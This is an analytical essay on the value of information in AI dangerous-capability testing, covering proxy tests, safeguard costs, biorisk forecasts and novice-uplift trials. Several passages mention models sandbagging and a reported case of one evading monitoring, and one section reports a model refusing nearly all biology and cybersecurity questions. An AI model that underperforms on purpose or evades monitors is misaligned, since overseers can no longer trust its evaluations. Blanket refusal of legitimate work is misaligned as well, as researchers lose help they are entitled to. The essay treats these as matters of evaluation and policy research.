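A cheap proxy can make an expensive study unnecessary if success on the proxy is a precondition for success in the study. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, builds a proposal on this idea. It pairs each "tripwire", which this field now mostly calls a capability threshold, with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within about a year. Its example for biology is an AI model guiding an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction.

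A limit eval would be slow and costly, and Karnofsky did not expect developers to run it routinely. Its main use at first would be to guide the design of cheaper tests. Once a team has described the limit eval, it can look for skills a model would need to succeed. For instance, a model that can't correct a beginner's mistakes in a written exercise is unlikely to guide that beginner through months of laboratory work. If the model fails the exercise, the team need not recruit participants for the limit eval.

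In the running example, suppose the developer can run one more automated test before deciding on the human study. Dangerous models fail it 2% of the time, while safe ones fail it 60% of the time. If the model fails, the probability of danger drops from 10% to 0.4%, and the human study is worth nothing, provided its errors are unrelated to those of the test. If the model passes, the probability rises to 21% and the human study is worth $13.9 million. The developer should run the automated test first and commission the study only if the model passes.

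The argument weakens if dangerous models often fail the test. The testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, which is why OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The model may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being detected when pushed to evade monitoring, although the company found it better aligned overall than its predecessor. A model that lacks the tested skill may also still be dangerous, because a user can supply what it lacks. If dangerous models failed the extra test 30% of the time instead of 2%, a failure would leave a 5.3% probability of danger, and the human study would still be worth $4.3 million.

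Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since being able to do an easier task rarely guarantees being able to do a harder one. Karnofsky applied this even to the limit eval. A model that did well on it might still be harmless outside controlled conditions, but there would be no practical way left to check. He argued that a developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it, even if the safeguards are costly.

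OpenAI used a chain of this kind in July 2026 for its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied their release, reports that Sol scored 96.7% on an internal set of hacking puzzles. That score was too high to show whether Sol had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI then had Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, in campaigns that lasted several days. Sol found promising leads but never produced a complete working attack, so OpenAI ruled out Critical capability. It extended this finding to Terra and Luna without repeating the full argument, because both had done worse than Sol on the cheaper proxy tests.

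That hard test needed no volunteers. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do without human intervention, so software can check most of it. The High threshold for biology concerns what a novice can do with the model's help, so any close test of it has to involve novices. Active Site's trial resembles Karnofsky's example more than any benchmark does, although its tasks were separate and fell well short of making a weapon. Because close tests in biology need novices, human studies will probably remain useful there after developers have automated most of the hard tests for hacking.

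### From low scores to precaution

Until about 2025, most advanced models belonged near the top of the table, where a study cannot change the decision. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. A few months earlier, Karnofsky had warned that easy tests would stop providing this reassurance once models improved.

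When that happened, the probability of danger rose into the range where a human study could have decided the matter, but developers mostly did not wait for one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards without having established that the model had reached the capability threshold for weapons of mass destruction, because it could no longer rule this out. A month later, OpenAI wrote that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, and described the protections it was preparing. Its 2025 policy already committed the company to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. The *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

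The same thing happened with cybersecurity in 2026, one capability level higher. On August 7, less than a month after ruling out Critical capability for Sol, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule it out for Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It immediately tightened security around Astra, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal uses that did not yet meet the new standard.

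OpenAI then investigated more fully. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of attacks on known software flaws. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 more recent ones, and Astra did far better than Sol on this too. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

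The investigation had value even though it confirmed what OpenAI was already doing, because a study is worth commissioning for the results it might have. If Astra had clearly failed the expert tests, OpenAI could have lifted some of the new controls. OpenAI also had to know what Astra could do to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough for release.

Whether it is reasonable to apply costly safeguards just because nobody can rule danger out depends on how large the harm could be. With the running example's numbers, it often isn't reasonable. At a 5% probability of danger, the developer would spend $30 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm. But the harm in the example is small compared with what these policies are meant to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a dangerous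 model, released without strong safeguards, has a 1% chance of leading to $300 billion of damage. Then H is $3 billion, and the decision boundary falls from 15% to 1%, so a developer that puts the probability of danger at 5% should apply the safeguards at once.

Higher stakes also change which studies are useful. At a 10% prior probability, perfect information is worth $27 million, but the 80%/90% study is now worth nothing, because a clearance leaves a 2.4% probability of danger and the developer will not drop its safeguards until that figure is below 1%. With the same rate of false alarms, the study would have to detect about 92% of dangerous models for a clearance to change the decision. The existing study can change the decision only if the prior probability is between about 0.13% and 4.3%. When the possible harm is very large, an imperfect study is therefore most useful early, while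 danger still seems unlikely. Once the proxies look worrying, the developer should either act or commission a much more accurate study.

### What a study is worth once the safeguards are on

A developer that has applied strong safeguards as a precaution can still use a study to find out whether it needs them. Its value then comes entirely from clearances. For a prior probability above the boundary, and a study good enough for the developer to act on its clearances, the value is

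(1 − p) × (1 − f) × C − p × (1 − s) × (H − C).

The first part is what the developer saves by dropping safeguards on safe models, and the second is what it loses by dropping them on dangerous ones. At p = 0.30 in the original example, this gives $18.9 million − $10.2 million = $8.7 million.

This assumes that the developer can still avoid the whole $30 million. Suppose instead that it has already spent $12 million building the safeguards, and the remaining $18 million is the cost of running them. Only that $18 million now counts as C, so the boundary falls to 9%. A clearance leaves a probability of 8.7%, just below the boundary, so the value of the study falls from $8.7 million to about $0.4 million, which is less than its price. Starting work on safeguards early may well be right, but it makes a later study of whether to drop them much harder to justify.

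The running costs can still be large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI applies this monitoring to training and testing with tools for its strongest models, and it extended the requirement to all of Astra's work with tools because Astra might be Critical. It also warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems. If a study could show that a model didn't need such checks, it would save computing power and prevent these interruptions for as long as the model remained in use.

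A developer might not relax its safeguards even if a study were reassuring. The main text of OpenAI's 2025 policy describes no procedure for doing so after such a result. It does allow the company to lower its requirements, under several conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A company might also fear bad publicity if it removed protections and something then went wrong. If it would keep the safeguards whatever the study found, the study has no value for this decision.

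The money may be better spent testing for the next capability threshold, since a model can be well above one threshold and close to another. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, so more evidence that they were High could hardly have changed its actions. It was still unclear whether Sol was Critical. That finding would have had greater consequences, because the 2025 policy requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

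Suppose that treating a model as Critical would cost $300 million, mostly in delayed training and sales, and that failing to treat a Critical model as one would cause $2 billion in expected harm. The boundary is again 15%. At a 10% prior probability, the same 80%/90% study would be worth $109 million, ten times as much as in the original example, and a developer could afford a far larger one. At 1%, it would still be worth nothing. In biology, the next threshold concerns help for experts, so testing for it would require one of the harder studies of expert teams.

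### Vague thresholds and actions written down beforehand

All of this assumes that the developer knows which results would change its action, but the published thresholds may be too vague for that. OpenAI's High threshold for biology gives no number for how much help to novices is "meaningful". If an uplift study found that novices with AI did 1.3 times as well as those without, the company could call this meaningful or not. Karnofsky criticised several developers' early thresholds for leaving a lot of room for interpretation in designing harder tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 policy because its sections on safeguards mostly leave out how much assurance OpenAI requires, so that it "isn't much of a commitment".

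The two also use different baselines. OpenAI measures help in biology against the tools available in 2021, while Active Site's control group used the internet of 2025. Even a precise estimate of the difference between Active Site's two groups would therefore not directly answer the question in OpenAI's policy, and both sides of an argument inside the company could cite the trial in their favour.

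The objection is serious, but it applies mainly to middling results. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity also has vague terms, such as "many hardened real-world critical systems". When Astra broke into a well-protected browser and operating system, OpenAI did not need an exact definition of "many" to draw a conclusion. A vague threshold causes the most problems when the true capability is close to it, which is also when a developer is most likely to want a study.

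A developer can remove much of the vagueness by writing down, before the study begins, what it will do after each result. Karnofsky's if-then commitments require certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain capability, with the developer delaying the model if necessary. UK government guidance similarly describes setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific measures at each one, and being ready to pause if those measures are missing. These commitments concern capabilities, so a team that commissions a study has to translate them into study results. It would name the comparison group, the outcome it will measure and the difference between the groups at which it will apply strong safeguards. It would also state what it will do if the study fails, for example because too many participants drop out.

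Writing down the action that would follow each possible result takes almost no effort, and it tests the case for the study before anyone has spent money on it. If the decision-makers choose the same action for every result, they should cancel the study or find a better one. If they can't agree on the actions, a result is unlikely to settle their disagreement later, when a release date is close.

A badly chosen fixed rule can be worse than no study, so the cutoff should follow from the probability of danger after each result and from the decision boundary. The plan should also allow for important evidence that nobody foresaw, such as a real attack during the study. OpenAI prefers to reach its findings through what it calls "holistic judgment", partly to account for weaknesses in a test's methods. That is a fair reason not to let one number decide everything, but before a company knows whether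 a result is favorable, it can list the weaknesses that would make it disregard that result.

A company can also choose not to follow its written plan. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The company can change the plan too. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models became Critical, but the update was still unfinished when Astra became Critical in September 2026. OpenAI had nevertheless delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its safeguards, much as the old policy required. An outside funder has less assurance that a developer will follow its plan. Before paying for a study, the funder can ask the developer to publish the action it plans to take for each result, so that any later change is at least visible.

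## Where the probabilities and harm estimates come from

The running example assumes a 10% probability of danger (p), $200 million of expected harm (H) and a $30 million cost for strong safeguards (C). A real developer has to estimate these numbers. It can work out much of C from its own engineering and usage records, but it depends on forecasts for p and H because no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, with or without AI.

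### What forecasters expect

The largest set of forecasts on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. They then estimated this probability again, supposing AI had each of 13 hypothetical capabilities, and for some of these, supposing protective measures were also in place. The table shows the median expert's answers.

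| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with AI models guarded against misuse and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the 1.5% that participants had given for that case then became their forecast. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later put a similar question to 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The second panel had more superforecasters, but that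 probably doesn't explain the difference, since superforecasters in the first study had answered much like the experts. People may instead react more strongly to a hypothetical capability than to a real one.

After the forecasters learned that AI had made no significant difference in the Active Site trial, their median forecast fell to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would be 0.7%.

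### Turning forecasts into p and H

A conditional forecast gives the probability of a disaster if some condition holds. A developer needs to estimate the probability p that its model has the dangerous capability, given its proxy scores, and the yearly risk of disaster with and without that capability. For each year the model is in use, H is the difference between the two risks multiplied by the loss from a disaster.

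The overall forecast must equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by p and 1 − p, which gives a rough check on p. If an expert puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk with the capability at 1.5%, they can't consistently put p above 0.3/1.5 = 20%, even if the risk without the capability is zero.

For H, the institute's 2025 figures imply that AI able to help half of non-experts would add 0.95 percentage points of risk a year. The fivefold result in the later survey implies an increase of about 0.4 points. If each outbreak kills 100,000 people and each death counts as $8.75 million, a figure the US emergency agency FEMA uses, the added harm is $8.3 billion a year under the first estimate and $3.5 billion under the second.

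Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached a much higher figure by breaking the risk into steps. He estimated how many people have various levels of scientific training, what share could make a virus, how many of those would not be stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and helped them plan attacks. Under those assumptions, the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose by 12,000 a year, equivalent to about $100 billion, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

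Most of the gap comes from the assumed size of the epidemic. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths. With that number, the two surveys imply $208 billion and $88 billion a year, one above his own annual figure and one below it.

All of these are totals for the world, while H is the harm that one release adds. If rivals already offer similar models, much of the risk exists without that release. The running example's $200 million would be about 6% of the lowest yearly total above, or 0.2% of Righetti's. Neither the surveys nor Righetti's model estimates the share that one release adds, and for a single developer that share may be the weakest number in the calculation.

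Another starting point is Karnofsky's search for AI capabilities that carry a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. For scale, the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and COVID-19 cost trillions. Karnofsky's thresholds are losses if the catastrophe happens, so each must be multiplied by a probability to get H. If "substantial" means 10% and "nontrivial" means 1%, both thresholds give H = $1 billion.

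Forecasts about AI in general are harder to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. At $8.75 million per death, 50 deaths come to about $440 million, so the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 200. Experts also put the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The difference may help a government, but a developer choosing safeguards for one model doesn't control the speed of the whole field.

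### What safeguards cost

C is easier to measure, and it has changed quickly. Many safeguards use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the company's classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and caused the model to refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. The next version added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

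Developers don't publish their engineering costs. Suppose ten engineers work on the classifiers for six months, at $500,000 a year each, and the model costs $100 million to run over its life. With the first version, C is $2.5 million + $23.7 million = $26.2 million. With the second, it is $3.5 million, and the decision boundary in the running example falls from about 13% to 1.75%. At a 10% probability of danger, the developer should now apply the safeguards, and the 80%/90% study is worth nothing, because even a clearance would leave the probability above the boundary. Karnofsky argues more generally that the less it costs to reduce a risk, the less anyone needs to prove that the risk is large. A developer with $2 million for a trial might do better to spend it on cheaper safeguards.

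The harm from refusals is harder to estimate, and an average can hide who suffers from them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an outside tester, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On another test, of long practical tasks, it refused about 35%. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a narrower filter had cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. The model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

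The loss to those researchers belongs in C if the calculation is meant to serve society, but it appears in the developer's accounts only as lost sales. The loss also shrinks as developers gain practice with safeguards. Righetti, writing for METR, expects that developers who deploy safeguards early will reduce false alarms through testing and customer feedback, which is roughly what happened with Fable 5.

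### Ranking questions by how much they would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has also used value-of-information scores to decide which questions are worth forecasting. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about which events would most change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

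The score is the expected change in belief. For each answer, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the new probability of extinction was from the old one, then weighted the result by the probability of that answer. They divided the total by the most that could be learned, so a question that would settle whether extinction happens scores 100%. The best question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, scored 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The ranking of individual questions is shaky because there were only eight forecasters and they gave many of their answers very quickly.

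The score doesn't measure what the answer is worth to a decision. By the same measure, the 80%/90% study in the running example would resolve 35% of the uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous. The study that never misses danger but clears only 35% of safe models would resolve 12%, about twice the score of the institute's best question, yet it is worth nothing to the developer because neither result would change its action. The scores are useful for finding candidate questions before anyone has specified a decision. Once a developer has specified one, it should rank studies by expected savings.

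### Are the numbers too weak to use?

There is good evidence that people make up the probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes, that a few extreme outcomes dominate the expected loss, and that a result like "$8.9 million" hides both problems.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. In Righetti's model, the hardest number to estimate is how many capable people would try to start an epidemic. In his example of the poison ricin, public records show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some experts told him that the true number of people intending an attack was above ten a year. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who did not yet know the result of the Active Site trial. A quarter of them put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Forecasters have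 also underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of research against the danger of new weapons. It treats forecasts of biological catastrophes from a tournament with 170 participants as the "gold standard". These forecasts may well be the best available, but they may still not be accurate enough to support a precise answer.

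A developer can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a probability. If it releases the model without strong safeguards, it is acting as though p is below C/H. Break-even analysis makes this easier by asking which values of p would make the study worthwhile. Setting the value of the study equal to its price K gives a lower and an upper limit:

- lower limit: (K + fC) / (s(H − C) + fC)
- upper limit: ((1 − f)C − K) / ((1 − f)C + (1 − s)(H − C))

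As before, s is the share of dangerous models that the study detects, and f is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. The table uses the 80%/90% study, a price of $2 million and safeguards that cost $30 million.

| Harm from a dangerous model (H) | Decision boundary | The study is worth its price if p is between |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30% | 8.5% and 61% |
| $200 million | 15% | 3.6% and 41% |
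| $1 billion | 3% | 0.6% and 11% |
| $10 billion | 0.3% | 0.06% and 1.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.03% | 0.006% and 0.12% |

A developer that can say only that p is between 5% and 25% can still use this table. It should commission the study if H is $200 million, and apply the safeguards and skip this study if H is $10 billion or more. The answer depends on where p lies in the range only when H is $100 million or $1 billion, so p is worth arguing about only in those two cases.

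The sceptic is also right about extreme losses. Most of the sources that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. His dollar range of $10 billion to $1 trillion shows the same effect if it covers 90% of the probability and the loss is lognormally distributed. The median loss is then $100 billion, but the mean is $266 billion, and the highest 5% of losses account for 40% of that mean. The expected loss is the mean, so a developer that uses the median could understate H by more than half.

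However large H is, a study can't be worth more than perfect information, which is worth at most (1 − p)C. At a 10% probability of danger, this limit is $27 million, whether H is $1 billion or $1 trillion. The argument over extreme losses therefore matters a great deal for whether to apply safeguards, but much less for how much to spend on research. If the developer would withhold the model instead of applying safeguards, C must include the lost sales and benefits, which raises the limit.

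Giving ranges instead of single numbers reduces false precision, but people also make their ranges too narrow. Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Some of the ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap, so at least one in each such pair must miss the true value. The typical range also widened with each step of the model, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to about a thousand for expected deaths. A developer that publishes a value-of-information analysis should therefore report the values at which the recommendation changes, as in the table, instead of a single net benefit.

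### When more evidence makes a cautious developer worse off

Some philosophers think that a person with very weak evidence should hold a range of probabilities, without treating any one value in it as the best guess. Good's theorem about free evidence can fail for someone who holds such a range.

Suppose the developer is confident that p is exactly 10%, and someone offers it a free test on which half of all models score high. The developer doesn't know whether dangerous models all score high because they are capable, or all score low because they deliberately underperform. A high score raises the probability of danger to 20% under the first theory and lowers it to zero under the second. A low score does the reverse. If the developer can't say how likely either theory is, its probability after any score is a range from 0% to 20%. The evidence has made its belief less precise, an effect known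 as dilation.

Suppose the developer judges each action by its worst expected loss. After either score, the worst expected loss without safeguards is 20% of $200 million, or $40 million, so the developer buys safeguards for $30 million. Without the test, it would have accepted an expected loss of $20 million. It would therefore pay up to $10 million not to see the result. A developer that gave each theory a 50% probability would still put the chance of harm at 10% after either score, so it would lose nothing by seeing the result.

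In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele prefer decision theories that permit people to avoid free evidence to theories that require them to avoid it. On a permissive theory, the developer may take any action that is best for some probability in its range, so it could look at the score and still go without safeguards. A practical solution is to try the test on models whose abilities are already known. If the developer can't do that, it has a good reason not to pay for the test.

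### When the developer has to prove safety

A precautionary rule requires the developer to apply strong safeguards until it has shown that the probability of danger is below some level, say 5%. At p = 10%, the developer has to spend $30 million to avoid $20 million of expected harm, so the rule costs $10 million on average. The 80%/90% study can recover that cost, because a clearance lowers the probability below 5% and the developer can then go without the safeguards. The expected loss with the study is still $9.1 million, but the loss without it is now $30 million instead of $20 million, so the study's value nearly doubles, from $10.9 million to $20.9 million.

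Under a rule that requires the probability of danger to be below 1%, the same study is worth nothing. The burden of proof also changes how to interpret a weak result. A small trial that finds no significant difference may barely change the probability of danger, and in that case the safeguards stay on.

Anthropic treated biology questions similarly when it launched Fable 5. Its assessments indicated that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, so it blocked nearly the whole subject, then allowed more questions after testing a narrower filter. The company said waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. While the broad block was in place, biologists and doctors had to use a weaker model for harmless work. A precautionary rule that counts only the harm from misuse would leave out the burden on these users, and so would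 undervalue any study that could show which restrictions are unnecessary.

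## How far one human study should move a belief

How far a result should change a developer's belief that a model is dangerous depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds, so a result with a ratio of 1 should leave the belief unchanged, however much the study cost. In the running example, a report of danger has a ratio of 0.80/0.10 = 8, so it multiplies the odds by 8, while a clearance divides them by 4.5.

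Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio must refer to models with the same proxy scores as the one under study. The developer has already used those scores to arrive at its 10%, so it would count the same evidence twice if it treated a study that measures the same thing as independent. Suppose experts grade plans that people write with a model's help, and they flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Safe models that do well on written benchmarks also tend to produce good written plans, so the graders might flag 40% of those. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 0.80/0.40 = 2. A flag raises the probability of danger from 10% to 18% instead of 47%, and the study is worth $2.8 million instead of $10.9 million.

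A human study adds most when it tests something the proxies leave out. In biology, the obvious candidate is whether a beginner can do the physical work.

### What happened in the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial tested this with 153 novices over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which together model the production of a virus.

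Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Most of the other measures favoured AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was largest in cell culture, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart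 of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62.

Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted higher completion rates for the core tasks, 12% in the internet group and 27% in the AI group. The researchers had planned for 18.8% and 40.4%.

### What the result rules out

If we treat the pooled estimate as normal on a log scale, its standard error is (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74)/3.92 = 0.32. The value for no effect is 1.09 standard errors below the estimate, and the value for a threefold effect is 2.32 above it. The trial's likelihood ratio for no effect over a threefold effect is therefore exp[(2.32² − 1.09²)/2], or about 8 to 1.

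The table extends this to smaller effects. The last column uses only the core tasks and does not rely on the statistical model. It gives the probability that, with nine successes in total, four would fall in the AI group.

| Possible effect of AI | Pooled estimate | Core tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.8 to 1 for this effect over none | 1.5 to 1 for no effect |
| 2-fold | about even | 2.5 to 1 for no effect |
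| 3-fold | 8 to 1 for no effect | 6.5 to 1 for no effect |

The trial is fairly good evidence against a threefold effect, but it barely distinguishes no effect from a 1.5-fold effect, and the two columns point in opposite directions.

These ratios are approximate. The researchers fitted the Bayesian model behind the pooled interval after seeing the data, so the interval partly reflects the model's assumptions. It also describes a hypothetical new task, not the whole workflow. Centring the calculation on the middle of the interval instead of on 1.42 raises the 8 to 1 ratio to 10 to 1. The core-task figures rest on very few people. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing that result, and two more successes in the AI group would have cut the 6.5 to 1 ratio to about 3 to 1.

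What a developer should conclude from the pooled result depends heavily on how much uplift it counts as dangerous, so it can't interpret the result until it has decided that. Suppose a safe model has no effect on novices and the prior probability of danger is 10%. If a dangerous model triples novices' success rate, the pooled result lowers the probability of danger to 1.4%. If a dangerous model raises their success rate only 1.5-fold, the same result raises the probability to 16.5%, just above the 15% boundary, although a smaller effect would presumably do less harm and so should have a higher boundary. If a dangerous model is equally likely to have a 1.5-fold, twofold or threefold effect, the probability barely changes, from 10% to 9.8%.

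The forecasters' main error was overestimating how many people would succeed. They expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, well above the 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. The evidence against their forecast of AI's effect is much weaker. They expected AI to multiply success by 2.25, and the pooled estimate favours no effect over that by only 1.5 to 1. The trial is therefore better evidence of how many novices could do this work in eight weeks with mid-2025 AI than of how much the AI helped them.

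Those low success rates also made the trial less informative than its designers intended. They had planned for a 90% chance of detecting roughly a tripling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the success rate seen in the internet group, the chance was 73% for a tripling and 36% for a doubling. With the usual 5% false-positive rate, an insignificant result from the planned trial would have divided the odds that the true effect was a tripling, rather than no effect, by 9.5. An insignificant result from the actual trial divides those odds by 3.5, and divides the odds of a doubling by only 1.5.

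In the running example, a study that detects 90% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones is worth $14 million. One that detects 36% is worth $4.8 million, although it might cost just as much. Pilot work that measures how often people succeed without AI can therefore be worth a lot if it helps researchers choose a task of the right difficulty.

### Larger effects on written tasks

The effect of AI is much clearer on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that 57 novices had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. By the method used for the Active Site trial, this result favours a fourfold effect over no effect by more than a million to one.

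The study should still move a belief about danger much less than that. Several of its eight task sets were existing benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. A developer that knows its model's score on that test could have predicted much of the gain. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. The study adds evidence, which the proxies lack, that novices can get a good part of a model's knowledge out of it, though not all.

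Suppose every dangerous model would produce a gain like this, but so would 80% of safe models with the same benchmark scores. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the probability of danger rises from 10% to 12%. More participants would make the estimate of the gain more precise without increasing this ratio, because the doubt is about whether the gain indicates danger.

Novices in the study gained nothing from AI on one task, a long virology exercise, where they scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave participants the key scientific paper, which left the AI less to contribute.

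Expert-graded studies of written plans have the same weakness. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic describes a trial that gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 33 protocols came from 28 people and five runs of the model working alone. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

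Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, versus 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those from the internet group. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best had two failures. Anthropic had decided to consider the result notable only if the average fell below 1.8, so the trial was reassuring by the company's own standard despite finding significant uplift. The Active Site trial found no significant uplift, but its results leave a doubling of success quite possible.

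However, each group had only ten people. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial (6.6 against 5.6). The newer model is unlikely to have been worse at this. The earlier group also had four days for the task instead of three, so a difference of one failure could easily come from chance or from the schedule.

The model working alone averaged 4.0 failures, about the same as the people who used it. If that holds for other models, a developer could replace much of this kind of human study with automated runs and keep only the graders. Automated runs can't replace studies of laboratory work in the same way, because the model can't do that work alone without equipment.

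### Where the errors come from

Some studies would miss the danger at any sample size because they use the wrong task, participants or model. If there is a 20% chance that a study has such a flaw, a dangerous model has at least a 20% chance of being cleared, so a clearance can divide the odds of danger by five at most. A developer who starts with a 10% probability of danger would still have a probability of about 2.2% or more after a clearance. If the possible harm is large enough to put the decision boundary at 1%, that developer would have to be at least 91% sure that the study could detect the danger before a clearance could change its decision.

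Unskilled use of AI is one such flaw. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four hours of training may not have been enough. But Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice might not have changed the outcome.

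*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their study based on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes how a trial result can mislead a developer. One practitioner said that a complete beginner might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Another distinguished between how well people use AI today and how well they will use it in the years after a release. A trial measures only how well they use it today, but a release decision depends on both.

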